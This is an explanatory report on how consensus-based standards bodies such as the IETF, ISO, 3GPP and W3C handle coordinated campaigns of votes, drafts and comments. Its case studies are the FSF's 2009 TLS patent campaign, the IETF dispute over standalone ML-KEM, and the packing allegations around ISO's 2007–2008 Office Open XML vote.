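# How consensus-based technical bodies withstand coordinated volume, and what that means for AI safety standards

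## What is a consensus-based technical body, and how can one be flooded?

A technical standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together, or that sets a common level of quality or safety. Standards specify the size of a shipping container, how a phone connects to a network abroad, and how a browser and a bank's server agree on an encryption key. A standards body is an organisation that publishes such specifications for others to adopt. Many standards bodies work by consensus, which means that participants argue over a text until they have dealt with the serious objections. Some of these bodies then vote, some vote only as a last resort, and some never vote.

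A body of this kind depends on whoever turns up. Its participants can read and answer only so much in a given time, a limit this report calls review capacity. Engineers reach that limit long before anyone tries to exploit it. Coordinated volume occurs when a single interest brings in many people, votes, documents or comments to try to steer or stall a decision. The committees now drafting safety standards for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with little supervision, also face this problem.

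Firms fight over the wording of standards because a choice between two equally good techniques can be worth a lot of money. A company whose products already use the chosen technique doesn't have to redesign them, and if it holds patents on the technique, its competitors may owe it royalties. States also care about the wording because they want to look after their own industries, and their regulators may later want to rely on the text.

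Most standards are voluntary when they are published and acquire legal force when a contract, safety regulation or statute refers to them. In the European Union, products that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the EU law it supports, so a manufacturer that ignores the standard has to prove compliance some other way. As ISO/IEC (2026) point out in their joint rulebook, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also gives international standards a special status, and a WTO committee has adopted six principles for deciding which standards qualify. One of the six is "impartiality and consensus", so the way a committee reached agreement can affect the legal standing of its standard.

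### Four bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols, or rules of communication, on which the internet runs. It has no members or membership fees, and anyone may join a mailing list or submit a working document, called an Internet-Draft. Working groups, each with a chair, discuss the drafts, which go through a final comment period, the last call, before approval. The IETF (2025) counted 8,590 participants in 2025, but it counted them by email address, so a person who used two addresses appears twice. For its July 2026 meeting in Vienna, early rates for the week were $1,180 on site and $335 online, according to the IETF (2026), and the organisers offered unlimited waivers of the online fee without checking who qualified.

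The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other fields and shares its procedures with the IEC, its electrical counterpart. Each member country has one national body that represents it. For each committee, a national body chooses either to participate, which obliges it to vote, or to observe, and it can change that choice at any time. National bodies also appoint the experts who draft the standards, and those experts act in a personal capacity.

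3GPP, the Third Generation Partnership Project, develops standards for mobile phone networks. It is run by seven regional standards organisations: two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, Korea and the United States. A company takes part by joining one of the seven and then submitting written proposals, called contributions. Under procedures in force since January 2026, several companies from the same corporate group may each be members, provided they declare the connection (3GPP, 2026).

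The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardises web technology, including the style sheets that control how a page looks. According to W3C's *Who we are* (2026), it has more than 330 members and about 50 staff. The annual fee depends on a member's revenue, type and location; the examples in W3C's *Membership Fees* range from $1,905 for a small company in India to €59,500 for a large one in France. Its decision rules appear in W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023), an edition of the Process Document that members replaced in August 2025. The main changes W3C (2025) listed concern approval stages, charters and votes of the whole membership, not how a working group judges consensus.

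| | IETF | ISO | 3GPP | W3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Anyone, as an individual | National bodies, one per country | Members of any of the seven regional partners | Any organisation; individuals may also join |
| What it costs | No membership fee; meeting fees, with online waivers | National dues, plus experts' travel and time | The regional partner's charges, plus travel and time | An annual fee scaled to revenue, type and country |
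| Who holds a vote | Nobody | Each national body, one vote | Each member on a group's voting list, one vote; at most 16 per corporate group | Each organisation in a group, one vote, only to break a deadlock |
| Who judges agreement | The working group's chair; a steering group at final approval | The committee's chair, followed by a ballot of countries | The chair; failing consensus, 71% of votes cast | The group's chair; W3C staff when the whole membership reviews a proposal |
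| Who hears appeals | The area director, then the steering group, then the Internet Architecture Board | The parent committee, then the technical management board, then the council | The Project Co-ordination Group | A Council drawn mainly from two elected boards, then the member representatives |

How much an extra recruit helps a campaign depends on the body. Adding a person to an IETF mailing list is free but brings no vote. A company that sends a second employee to a W3C group gains another voice in discussion but still has one vote. In 3GPP, a second subsidiary with its own membership does bring a second vote, up to a cap of 16, with no more than eight through the same regional partner. Gaining a vote in ISO means persuading a country's national body, which takes longer, though a campaign may need only a handful of votes.

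### Two meanings of consensus

The IETF works by rough consensus, which means a decision may stand once the group has considered and answered every technical objection, even if some people still disagree. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) argued that the group should judge consensus by whether objections remain open, and treat the number of supporters as at most a hint. He was describing an ideal, and complained in the same document that IETF practice had drifted towards voting.

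Formal consensus, as ISO defines it, means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. The committee's chair and other officers decide whether an interest is important enough and whether its opposition is sustained. A ballot usually follows.

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for door locks that open by phone. The draft lets a lock keep working for a day without a network connection. One engineer objects that a thief with a cancelled key could still get in during that day. The other nineteen members like the draft as it is.

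At the IETF, the chair would ask how the nineteen answer the engineer's objection. They might say that the lock can store a list of cancelled keys, or they might weigh the risk and conclude that locking residents out during a network failure would be worse. In either case, the chair may declare rough consensus even if the engineer still objects. If nobody has answered the objection, there is no rough consensus, and another hundred messages of support would not create it.

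At ISO the chair would also ask how much of the affected trade supports the engineer. If the engineer is alone, the committee records the objection in its minutes and continues work. If the insurers as a group maintain the objection in minuted meetings, the committee's leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but the insurers cannot veto the draft. Countries then vote on the draft. Under ISO/IEC rules, it passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

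If 20 participating countries vote 14 to 6 in favour of a draft, its 70% support meets the two-thirds test, but the draft fails because 30% against is too many. If ten observer countries also vote in favour, as they are entitled to do, the six negative votes make up only 20% of the thirty cast, and the draft passes without anyone having added an argument about stolen keys.

The other two bodies fall between these models. W3C defines consensus as substantial support with no sustained objection from anyone in the group, which is stricter than either model. However, the chair may record a decision over dissent after the group has duly considered it. 3GPP's chairs look for consensus and may call a vote when they cannot find it.

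### Four kinds of coordinated volume

Packing means adding members or voters, usually shortly before a decision, so that one side outnumbers the other. The ten observers in the example would count as packing if a lock manufacturer had recruited them. Packing works best where votes are counted, so an ISO or 3GPP ballot is more directly exposed to it than an IETF chair's ruling, though a full room can influence a chair whatever the rules are. Some bodies adopt balance rules, which limit the share of a committee's votes that one category of interest may hold.

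In a document flood, which needs no votes, one side submits more proposals or drafts than the group has time to read. Rival proposals then lose their place on the agenda, or weak ones get through with little scrutiny. Recognising a flood requires some knowledge of the group's usual load. In 2025, a normal year, the IETF had 138 active working groups. Participants submitted 3,274 different Internet-Drafts and the IETF published 208 finished documents, or roughly sixteen drafts for each publication. A high count is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and better signs are a sudden rise, a single origin and proposals that repeat one another.

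A comment flood is a large number of similar messages or objections sent during a review period. Rules meant to make review fair leave technical bodies vulnerable to it. ISO committees must respond to every comment they receive, and W3C working groups should answer each substantive comment publicly, with reasons. A comment that takes ten minutes to write can take several people an afternoon to answer. W3C's rules reduce this burden a little by having the group set a deadline for the reviewer to react to its answer, so a reviewer who stays silent cannot hold up the work. W3C also warns that many detailed reviews may all come from a small segment of the people affected.

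Outlasting opponents means spreading the volume over months or years. An employer that can afford to send staff to every meeting has them repeat the same point until the other side runs out of time or money. Resnick doesn't count it as agreement when an exhausted minority says "Forget it, do what you want", because their objection is still unanswered. Outlasting is the hardest of the four kinds to prove, because from the outside it looks the same as an honest engineer stubbornly repeating an objection, which is sometimes correct.

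### Capture and sincere crowds

Capture is a lasting state in which a body's results serve one interest. Coordinated volume may help to cause it, but a company can also capture a body without a crowd. A W3C chair appoints the editors of a specification and makes the final decision on whether the group agrees. An ISO chair may serve for up to nine years and, with the other officers, decides which interests count as concerned. Holding such a post gives someone more influence over a text than sending a thousand emails would. Paid time also gives influence, since the people who write the drafts are mostly those whose employers let them. In the IETF's 2025 community survey, 53.3% of respondents came from business and 9.2% from civil society. Those shares indicate who can afford to take part, but they do not show that anyone has captured the IETF, which includes many businesses with opposed aims.

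The remedies also differ. 3GPP's rule that a group's chair and vice chairs should come from different corporate groups, if other candidates are available, makes it harder for one company to hold all the posts, but it doesn't help a delegate with four hundred unread contributions. Sorting duplicate comments into batches saves that delegate time but does nothing about a partisan chair.

A flood of similar messages can also come from sincere participants. If a standard would break screen readers, hundreds of blind users might write in during the same week, perhaps because an association told them about the deadline. Answering them uses up review capacity, but they are not attacking the process, even if the association asked them to write. The standard affects them, and W3C chairs have a duty to consider legitimate objections from the general public. The relevant questions are whether the participants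 have a stake or a view of their own, and whether someone is concealing who sent them. Counting messages can't answer either question, and some cases will be mixed, such as employees who share their company's opinion but whose company also asked them to write.

### Three harms, and what it means to withstand them

Coordinated volume can lead a body to adopt or reject a text that it would have treated differently on the same arguments without the extra participants. A body withstands this if its decisions follow the technical arguments. Nobody can rerun a ballot without the newcomers, so the evidence is usually indirect. It includes whether the newcomers brought information, whether the outcome would flip with their votes removed, and whether an appeal body looked at the substance.

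Flooding can also delay a result, which may be all that a company with an older product wants. A group withstands delay if the time it spends depends on how many distinct problems people raise, and hardly at all on how many times they raise them. It may still miss its original date, because some objections deserve months of work. ISO has one safeguard against delay, which is that work on a draft continues while an appeal is pending, up to and including the approval stage.

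The remaining harm is that participants give up. Reviewers stop reading, small organisations stop sending representatives, and a chair declines another term. A body withstands this if people with relevant knowledge, including those on the losing side, are still taking part a year or two later. Official records show this poorly, because someone who gradually stops taking part files no objection and appears in no tally.

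Protection against one harm can make another worse. A duty to answer every comment keeps a majority from ignoring a valid objection, but it also lets a spammer use up the volunteers' time. Higher fees or a waiting period before voting would make packing harder, but they would also turn away the association of blind users.

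## Can a mass campaign change an IETF decision?

In theory, it cannot. Resnick argued that recruiting a crowd ("vote stuffing") should not change an IETF decision as long as the chair looks for unresolved technical objections instead of counting supporters. Two disputes over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, test that claim. In 2009, the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for software that anyone may use and modify, urged its supporters to write to the IETF about a patent. Since 2025, cryptographers, engineers and US National Security Agency (NSA) staff have disagreed over a method for agreeing on encryption keys.

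### How rough consensus handles a crowd

In Resnick's account, much depends on how the chair words the question. If a chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, people who mildly prefer something else will say no. Asking the same about format B brings out different complaints, and the group looks deadlocked. Resnick would instead ask whether anyone cannot live with A, and why. The group can then change the draft, convince the objector that the problem is tolerable, or decide that a fix is not worth making. If the group rejects the fix, the chair should explain why to the objector.

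An objection still needs an answer after the person who raised it has left the discussion. Two factions also must not agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals, because that leaves the group with two unsolved problems and no consensus on either.

At meetings, a chair who wants a sense of the room sometimes asks each side to hum. A show of hands would also work, but it suggests that the number of hands matters. Resnick thought a hum should start a discussion, with the chair inviting people who dislike the louder side's choice to explain what is wrong with it. He complained that some chairs simply declared the louder side the winner. Hums are also easy to sway, since some people hum louder than others and the order of the questions can change the result. Final decisions belong on the mailing list rather than in meetings.

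Two extreme cases show what Resnick meant. Suppose a hundred people support a protocol and five point out that it will congest the network and has no way to back off. If nobody answers the five, there is no consensus, even if all hundred write in during last call to say the document is ready. Now suppose five experts have settled on a well-tested algorithm over one member's more elegant alternative. That member gets a hundred people to write in for his version, mostly colleagues who have never taken part before, some of them from sales and marketing. If the chair asks each of them for new information and nobody replies, the chair may still declare rough consensus for the well-tested algorithm.

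Suppose the door-lock committee has settled the worry about locks working offline for a day by having each lock store a list of cancelled keys. During last call, a manufacturer whose locks need a constant connection gets 100 employees to write that offline use is unsafe. The chair asks each of them what problem the list fails to solve. Ninety-six don't answer and three repeat themselves. The last one, who installs locks in hotels, replies that the list holds fifty keys and a large hotel cancels two hundred a day.

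That reply reopens the question, as it would have if it had arrived alone. The other ninety-nine employees have added nothing. Even if a rival company now sends 300 messages of support, the hotel problem stays open until the group enlarges the list, restricts the standard to homes, or explains why the limit is acceptable for hotels. Somebody had to write a hundred queries to find the one useful answer, so Resnick's method protects the decision much better than the chair's time. But a chair who had discarded the whole batch as a campaign would have missed the fault.

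The method is also only advice. The IETF published Resnick's document as Informational, and it changes no procedure. It departs from a 1994 rulebook, under which the "dominant view" of a working group was to prevail, though dominance was not to be judged by volume or persistence. The rulebook's 1998 successor, RFC 2418 (RFCs are the numbered series in which the IETF publishes its finished documents), adds that 51% of a group is not rough consensus and that 99% is better than rough, but it doesn't say where between those figures rough consensus begins.

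### What the chair decides, and who can overrule it

RFC 2418 leaves it to a working group's chair to judge whether the group has reached rough consensus. Each group also has an area director, a member of the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which gives final approval to documents. The area director may step in if the chair asks or if circumstances call for it.

Anyone who thinks a chair made the wrong decision can appeal under RFC 2026, the IETF's rules on the standards process. The complaint goes first to the chair, then to the area director, the IESG and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), with two months to appeal each decision. The final appeal is to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation, who hear complaints that the rules themselves are unfair. Resnick considered a technical error always a valid ground for appeal. The people who hear an appeal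 choose their own procedure. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), a ruling on one such appeal, the IESG interpreted the rules as allowing private discussion as long as the decision and its reasons are public.

An appeal is better suited to correcting a plain omission, such as an unanswered objection, than a misjudgment about a crowd. Resnick conceded that an appeal in his case of five against a hundred would be "incredibly difficult" for the appeal body to sort out.

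### The patent campaign of 2009

The FSF targeted a draft that let the two ends of a TLS connection exchange authorization data during setup. One of its two authors, Mark Brown, was affiliated with RedPhone Security, which had a patent claim on the subject. The IESG asked the IETF for comments on the draft four times, and its *Fourth Last Call* (2009) describes the first three rounds. In the table, "proposed standard" means the entry level of the IETF's standards track, and "experimental" means publication outside that track.

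| Last call | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Publish as a proposed standard? | The IESG approved the draft in June 2006, then withdrew its approval after RedPhone disclosed its patent claim that November |
| Second | Publish as a proposed standard, given the patent claim? | No consensus |
| Third | Publish as experimental, given the patent claim? | No consensus; many objected to publication on any track because of the patent terms |
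| Fourth, January to February 2009 | Publish as a proposed standard, given a new statement from RedPhone? | The IETF published the draft as experimental in May 2010 |

RedPhone said in its new statement that the techniques in the draft did not infringe its rights. *FSF's comment on draft-housley-tls-authz-extns* (Free Software Foundation, 2009) explains why this was not enough. The assurance covered programmers who built the extension into their software, but RedPhone also listed four ways of using the extension that its patent might cover. Users could therefore still need a licence, and the wording did not limit the claim to those four uses. GnuTLS, a free implementation of TLS, had already removed the extension because of the earlier disclosure and would not restore it.

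One message would have been enough to make this precise objection, but the FSF also issued a public appeal. By 10 February, the day before the deadline, the list had received about a hundred nearly identical messages, as estimated by Noel Chiappa, a long-standing participant who expected more. Each went to thousands of subscribers. Chiappa wrote to the FSF and members of its board that repeating an argument a hundred times doesn't improve it, and compared the campaign to refiling the same legal brief with a judge who then has to read every copy. He also argued that the IETF should resist on principle, because if it yielded to one email campaign it would get more, including from large companies that told their staff to write in.

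Dean Anderson (2009) disputed that description of a last call in *Re: FSF campaign against TLS-authz*. He replied that technical argument belongs to the drafting stage and that the IESG uses a last call only to find out whether people approve. On that view, a hundred short messages of opposition gave the IESG the information it had requested.

Other reactions mixed agreement on patents with annoyance at the mail. Carsten Bormann, quoted by Todd Glassey (2009) in *Re: Current mailbombing is instigated by FSF*, had a lot of sympathy for the cause but said the campaign had disabled a list that might have helped to resolve the issue. Nottingham (2009), in *The FSF, IETF and Use Patents*, credited the FSF with caring about patents on use but said that people who had not read the draft were making the FSF look stupid. Paul Hoffman (2009), in *Re: FSF's comment on draft-housley-tls-authz-extns*,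 asked why the FSF had picked this document when companies had declared patents on so many others. The FSF answered in its comment that most of the writers worked in related fields and had thought about what they sent, and it suggested a separate address for comments. Lawrence Rosen (2009), a technology lawyer, was the most welcoming. In *RE: why to contact the IETF*, he said he didn't know whether users would need a licence, thanked the campaigners for raising the question, and proposed asking patent experts.

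The IESG had approved the draft of *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Authorization Extensions* by mid-October 2009, according to the IETF's history of the document. It appeared as RFC 5878, with experimental status (Brown and Housley, 2010).

The patent argument explains this history better than the number of messages does. The IESG withdrew its first approval because of when RedPhone disclosed its patent claim, and it attributed the failure of the third call to the patent terms. The FSF had told its supporters that a strong enough voice would stop approval "on any level" until RedPhone removed the threat entirely, but a hundred messages did not achieve that. The draft did better in 2009, with softer patent terms and a full-scale campaign against it, than it had in the third call, when even experimental publication failed.

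The campaign may still have helped keep the draft off the standards track, where the IESG had proposed to put it. The evidence can't separate the effect of the volume of messages from that of the patent argument, because the messages made that argument. The FSF had run an earlier mailing in October 2007, so the older objections may also have come partly from campaigning. Not everyone saw experimental status as a defeat for RedPhone. *TLS-authz*, a page on the campaigners' End Software Patents wiki, calls such documents almost as influential as normal standards.

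### The fight over standalone ML-KEM

Before a browser and a server can encrypt anything, they must agree on a secret key while someone may be listening. The usual method relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST standardised in 2024, relies on a different mathematical problem and is designed to resist such an attack. A hybrid method uses both, so an eavesdropper who has recorded a session must break both to read it. Standalone ML-KEM leaves out the elliptic curve, so if someone later finds a serious flaw in ML-KEM, every recorded session that used it alone could become readable.

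The IETF has already made clear that it prefers hybrid key agreement, which combines a post-quantum algorithm with a traditional one. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski) specifies the hybrids on the standards track, and the TLS working group agreed to mark the main one as recommended. The dispute is over whether to also publish a specification for the standalone post-quantum version, as an Informational document without a recommendation. Supporters want it for customers who have to follow NIST's rules, and some think it is simpler. Opponents reply that keeping the traditional algorithm as a safeguard adds almost no overhead and that readers will take any RFC as an endorsement.

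On 1 April 2025, the group's chairs asked whether to adopt the draft as a working document, and two weeks later they declared consensus. Two of the three chairs, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, made that decision because the third had written the draft and stood aside. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who opposed adoption, complained the same day. On the cr.yp.to blog (2025), he counted 20 people in favour, two in favour with conditions and seven against, and concluded that this was a majority but not consensus.

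Bernstein then waited more than six months for an answer on whether the chairs had been right to call rough consensus. In June he sent the area directors his *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (Bernstein, 2025). Paul Wouters, the director responsible for the group, declined to process it, mainly because Bernstein had rejected the IETF's standard terms for reusing contributions in the document. The IESG backed Wouters on 1 October without ruling on consensus, although it disagreed with him that Bernstein's email filter, which might ask senders to pay $250, was a reason to refuse a complaint. After a further appeal, the IESG (2025) acknowledged on 31 October that the central question of consensus was still open and told Wouters to answer it.

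Wouters thought they had. His review for the IETF (2025) lists everyone who responded by name: 23 in favour, six against and one ambivalent. He observed that the supporters had given few reasons, which he called typical. Objectors claimed that lacking a hybrid was a basic flaw, and he answered that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM and that the IETF was not phasing out every non-hybrid method. They also claimed that hybrids added no burden, and he answered that hybrids take extra work to implement and maintain. He attributed the remaining objections to personal opinions about risk and trust.

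This answer meets Resnick's standard because it addresses the arguments and explains why they failed. Its weakness is that it came from Wouters, who had already replied to the substance of Bernstein's complaint in April. The IESG later defended that reply as an attempt to save Bernstein time. In a complaint to the IAB on his website, cr.yp.to (2026), Bernstein says he was told of a public post from October 2025 in which Wouters allowed for the possibility that dozens of participants and leaders were all corrupt and "only djb is right". Whatever Wouters meant by the post, he was not new to the dispute when he wrote the review a few weeks later.

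The chairs' next decision went the other way. They held a last call on the draft in November 2025. According to the cr.yp.to blog's *NSA and IETF, part 4* (2025), IETF management censored one of Bernstein's objections during it. In December, Salowey (*Re: WG Last Call*, 2025) announced that there was no consensus to publish, although the largest group of participants wanted the draft published as it stood. A significant number wanted changes first, and a few opposed publication altogether. He sent the draft back to its author to add text on why people might prefer a hybrid. If the chairs had gone with the largest group, they would have published in December, so this is good evidence for Resnick's claim.

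A second last call ended in February 2026 without settling the matter. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked the chairs to treat his concerns as a blocking objection, and a supporter of the draft replied that rough consensus is "not veto-based". Under Resnick's rules, an unanswered objection does block a document, but the person who raised it doesn't decide whether the answer is good enough.

### The third last call

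In June 2026 the chairs tried again. In *WG Last Call*, Salowey (2026) asked the group whether to publish a document specifying standalone ML-KEM. Without rough consensus, the group would drop the draft. He asked people to state their position without further discussion, because most of the arguments had already come up several times. The chairs had grounds to ask again because the group had since marked the main hybrid as recommended and banned the reuse of key material across connections, and 3GPP and two other standards bodies had written that they needed a stable reference.

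But the wording was close to what Resnick had warned against. He thought that asking for supporters and opponents at the end of a debate could amount to a vote, and people outside the group understood this request as one. On 2 July, Andrew Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, told a cryptography mailing list that "the vote closes July 8". He argued that a hybrid adds only 32 bytes and under a millisecond of computing time. Another contributor to the same discussion saw "room packing", wanted to counter it, and admitted to taking part in it.

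Huitema (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, pointed out that the IETF was not abandoning hybrids and that anyone who said so was misinformed or using extreme debating tactics. Another reply there compared newcomers to truck drivers, thousands of whom may cross a bridge without anyone asking them how to design it. This call drew more than 200 messages despite the request to avoid discussion, up from about 40 for the 2025 adoption call.

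Each camp could point to a group of connected respondents on the other side. Bernstein counted six NSA employees among the draft's supporters in this round, and he thinks the agency is driving the document. At least one message came from an NSA address, so its writer wasn't hiding the connection. The agency's staff may well want the specification for their own systems, and sharing an employer doesn't make their answers insincere. But six similar answers from one employer are poor evidence of six independent judgements, as are similar answers from people who wrote in because Lee had asked them to.

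Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July. More people had supported publication than opposed it, but he said that numbers alone did not decide the matter. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among earlier participants and people with demonstrated expertise (Ivezic, 2026, *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*). Hours later Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the figures and how the chairs had weighed them. Salowey answered that the messages were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would release no further analysis.

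Individual arguments still mattered. Jacob Appelbaum objected that ML-KEM shows the other party raw output from a computer's random number generator, which could help an attacker if the generator is weak. One participant thought this objection alone could stop the draft. Viktor Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, dismissed it as scaremongering and said anyone with a poor generator should get a better one. The chairs continued with the draft but added a passage on randomness in response. Muhammad Usama Sardar, an earlier critic, said revisions had resolved his technical objections, but Tanja Lange, another cryptographer, said the group had addressed none of hers.

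The IESG (2026) then opened a last call to the whole IETF, which ran until 13 August. The decision was still open the next day. In the cr.yp.to blog's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), Bernstein already listed the appeals that would remain if the IESG approved the draft, and predicted that the draft might be published before anyone ruled on them. He had also complained to the Internet Society in December 2025, and its board was due to discuss in late July how to handle the complaint.

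### How much rests on the chair

Vote stuffing fails only if the chair ignores the count, and the "7/10" was a count. Counting only experienced people was a sensible precaution against recruits, and it probably reduced the effect of appeals on outside mailing lists. But Resnick applied his test to experts too. If seven specialists support a draft and three have an objection that nobody has answered, the majority doesn't settle the matter. The chairs may have gone through every objection and found each one answered, and their changes suggest that they took at least some seriously. But they published the fraction without their reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether every objection was answered.

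Ivezic, a consultant who thought publication was defensible, criticised the chairs on this point. He wanted to know how they had chosen the group of experts and why they considered each main objection answered. Explaining this would have taken a reasonable amount of work. Wouters had done much the same for the adoption call in a single email, which listed thirty names and replied to each line of argument. Bernstein could then dispute his figures in detail.

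An appeal is a weak substitute for that kind of account. The people who decide an appeal can choose their own procedure, and in Bernstein's case they spent months on the form of his complaint, partly because he refused to change it. The area director who finally considered the substance had already argued with him about it. A careful chair can disregard a hundred recruited messages, as Resnick said, but a careless or partisan chair could announce the same "roughly 7/10", and the people hearing the appeal would have little to check it against.

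## How did late-joining members affect ISO's vote on Office Open XML?

Countries vote on ISO's standards, and nobody there may discount a vote because the voter joined recently, whereas an IETF chair can disregard a hundred recruits who have nothing to add. This rule mattered in 2007 and 2008, during the fight over Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format Microsoft designed for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. ISO's members rejected the format in September 2007 and approved it the following March. In between, people accused Microsoft of packing committees in several countries, and Microsoft accused its rivals of doing the same.

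ISO already had a standard for office documents, the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which IBM and Sun Microsystems backed. Approving Office Open XML as a second standard mattered because governments had begun to ask for open standards. *Gouverner la standardisation par les changements d'arène* (Diaz, Dudouet and colleagues, 2009), a political-science paper on the case, cites a French official who said his department had put its rules on document formats on hold because of the ISO process. The draft rules had favoured ODF.

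### Two tests on the fast track

Microsoft first took its specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as an Ecma standard. In December 2006, Ecma submitted it to JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and the IEC for information technology. Ecma's liaison status allowed it to use the fast track, on which a finished document arrives as a draft international standard and countries go straight to review and voting (ISO, 2008). Countries had one month to raise initial problems and five months to vote on more than 6,000 pages, or about forty pages a day.

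Like the door-lock standard in the earlier example, the draft needed two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against, excluding abstentions. JTC 1 had 41 participating members, but 104 countries could vote, including observers and countries with no role in the committee.

A campaign could therefore recruit countries in two ways. A friendly observer that upgraded to participating status would add a yes vote to the first test. A friendly country that had never followed the subject could help with the second test by voting yes, as the ten observers did in that example.

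### Sweden's 23 new members

Each national body chooses how to decide its country's vote. The Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) left the decision to a working group open to any organisation for 17,000 kronor, or about $2,500. Discussion there had mostly gone against OOXML. Then 23 organisations joined shortly before the group's meeting on 27 August 2007. Linux Magazine's *Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden* reports the claims of FFII, a campaign group that opposed the format. FFII said that about 20 of the new members were Microsoft partners, that 19 had applied after 23 August, and that none had attended any sessions. Krantz, a Swedish blogger, named 18 of the newcomers, all of them Microsoft partners.

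The group voted for OOXML by 25 to 6, with 3 abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote*. The tally doesn't show how each newcomer voted. If the 18 on Krantz's list all voted yes, the other members voted seven to six in favour. If 20 partners voted yes, the others voted six to five against. In either case, the recruits turned a divided committee into one with a large majority.

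In a leaked memo, Microsoft's Swedish office asked partners to join and offered them "marketing support" and other resources, according to EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007). Jason Matusow, Microsoft's standards director, wrote in a blog post, Microsoft's *Open XML*, that one employee had told two partners they would have to pay the fee themselves but had also mentioned marketing activities and extra support. By his account, the employee told both partners within hours to disregard the message, and managers informed SIS when they found out. Matusow said the episode had no effect on the vote.

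BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) pointed out that a second Microsoft manager, Tom Robertson, had said the offer included money, which Matusow had not mentioned. Diaz and colleagues doubted that an employee would make such an offer without authority, but acknowledged that they had no evidence that Microsoft's management was involved.

Matusow did not deny that Microsoft had encouraged partners to join. He said IBM had called many of the same companies and asked them to vote no, that Google had also joined the Swedish group late, and that Red Hat and others had done the same on the American committee. He argued that all of this was within the rules and that the companies were free to vote as they liked. Much of that is fair, since a firm that sells software for Office has a stake in its file format. But a partner that joins days before a vote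 at its supplier's request has had little time to read the 6,000-page specification.

On 30 August, SIS annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once. In a statement translated by OS2World (2007), SIS said its board had acted solely on its rule of one vote per member and was taking no position on OOXML. The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007) also made clear that the late arrivals were not a reason. If everyone had voted once, SIS would have had no stated ground for annulling the result, and Sweden would have voted yes.

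There was no time for another meeting before the international ballot closed on 2 September, so Sweden abstained. The draft would still have failed in September if Sweden had voted yes, and would still have passed in March had it voted no.

### Eleven countries upgrade

*OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) reported that eleven countries became participating members of JTC 1 in the two weeks before the ballot closed. They were Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. Nine voted for OOXML, Ecuador voted against it, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained.

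Andrew Updegrove, a standards lawyer whose firm represented the consortium behind ODF, had predicted that most of the late-joining members would vote yes. In *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* (Updegrove, 2007), he presumed that Microsoft had urged them to upgrade their membership, but said their motives could be inferred only from their votes.

The draft failed anyway. Participating members voted 17 to 15 in favour, with 9 abstentions, which gave the draft 53% support when it needed 66.7%. Among all 87 countries that responded, 51 were in favour, 18 were against and 18 abstained. Excluding abstentions, 26% of the votes were negative, just over the limit, according to the ISO announcement in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007).

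Without the eleven upgrades, participating members would have rejected the draft by 14 to 8, with 36% in favour. The upgrades moved support more than halfway from there to the required two-thirds. The draft failed the second test by a single vote, with 18 negatives out of 69, when 17 would have been 24.6% and under the 25% limit. Seventeen countries with no status in JTC 1 helped bring it that close. Fifteen of them voted yes and none voted no, and without them a third of the votes would have been negative.

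Electronic Frontier Finland (2007), a digital-rights group critical of the process, tested whether these patterns could be due to chance. Among countries that did not abstain, 90% of the new participating members voted yes, compared with 36% of the older ones. If both groups had been equally likely to support the draft, a difference this large would have occurred less than 1% of the time (p = 0.0073). This is strong evidence that the newcomers differed from the older members, but it doesn't explain why. Microsoft may have recruited them, or countries that already liked the format may have upgraded so that their votes would count for more.

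The group also compared votes with Transparency International's index of perceived corruption and found that countries with worse scores were more likely to vote yes, but this result is weaker. The first test gave a p-value of 0.073, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The next day, the group switched to a test it considered more suitable and got 0.019 for all countries, but 0.085 for participating members. Choosing a test after seeing the data makes a low p-value less convincing. In a message forwarded in Rigamonti (2007), *OOXML vote and corruption*, Allin Cottrell reported that a third method seemed to give stronger evidence, but he used the same votes, so his result wasn't independent confirmation. Perceived corruption also tends to go with poverty, and a poor country's standards office may have fewer engineers to find faults in a long document.

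When Electronic Frontier Finland (2008) repeated the analysis on the final vote, it no longer found a significant correlation, because many countries with good scores had switched to yes and several of the remaining opponents had poor scores. To its credit, the group published this result too.

### The committee that could not get a quorum

Some countries had also joined SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee for document formats. Its secretariat manager, Ken Holman, welcomed eleven new participating members in two weekly memos, one just before the ballot closed and one just after. Most had voted for OOXML, but New Zealand and South Africa had voted against it. Joining SC 34 gave them no extra weight in the OOXML ballot, because only participating status in JTC 1 counted.

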